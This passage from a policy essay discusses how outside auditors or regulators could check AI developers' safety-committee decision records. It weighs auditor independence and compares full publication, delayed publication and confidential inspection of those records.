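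An assessor can depend on a lab without being paid by it. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But it needs OpenAI's agreement for the broader assessment it hopes to carry out in early 2027. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI may be even more delicate. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

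A regulator could choose the auditor of decision records and pay it with a levy on all large developers. The committee is more independent than management, but it should not choose the auditor because the auditor would be examining the committee's conduct. A levy would need legislation, and a regulator might appoint a firm without enough technical knowledge. Both problems seem less serious than letting a company dismiss an auditor who found a false record.

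### Publishing the records or inspecting them in private

Outsiders could check the records in three ways, and each involves some sacrifice.

| | Full publication at launch | Publication after a delay | Confidential inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Anyone | Anyone, but later | An auditor or regulator |
| Effect on discussion | Strong pressure to script the meeting | Some pressure | Least pressure, though members know an auditor may read the record |
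| Risk to security and trade secrets | High | Lower, as models become outdated | Low if the auditor works on site |
| Main weakness | Members write for the public | Mistakes may come out too late to correct | The public has to trust the auditor |

Publishing the records in full at launch would probably damage them the most. Members would know that competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers would read every sentence within hours, and the company would have to remove much of the technical evidence for security reasons. The published version might look much like an ordinary announcement.

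The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in publishing meeting transcripts would be too long for AI. ChatGPT did not exist in December 2021, and most of OpenAI's directors from that time have since left the board. A delay of one or two years would protect most commercial secrets and still release the records while the people who made the decision could answer for it. Some details of dangerous capabilities might have to stay private for longer.

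Confidential inspection is probably the best starting point, because an auditor can read the full record while there is still time to correct a problem. But outsiders must then trust the auditor, whom they cannot observe either. The public log helps a little, since anyone can check that each launch has a record and that the auditor has accounted for every number. Publishing redacted records a year or two later would help more, because outsiders could then judge the auditor's work as well as the committee's.

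A much simpler first step would be an annual count of the releases a company's committee reviewed, delayed, refused or approved with conditions. Kolter has already given part of such a count in court. With a numbered log, an auditor could also check the count against the records.
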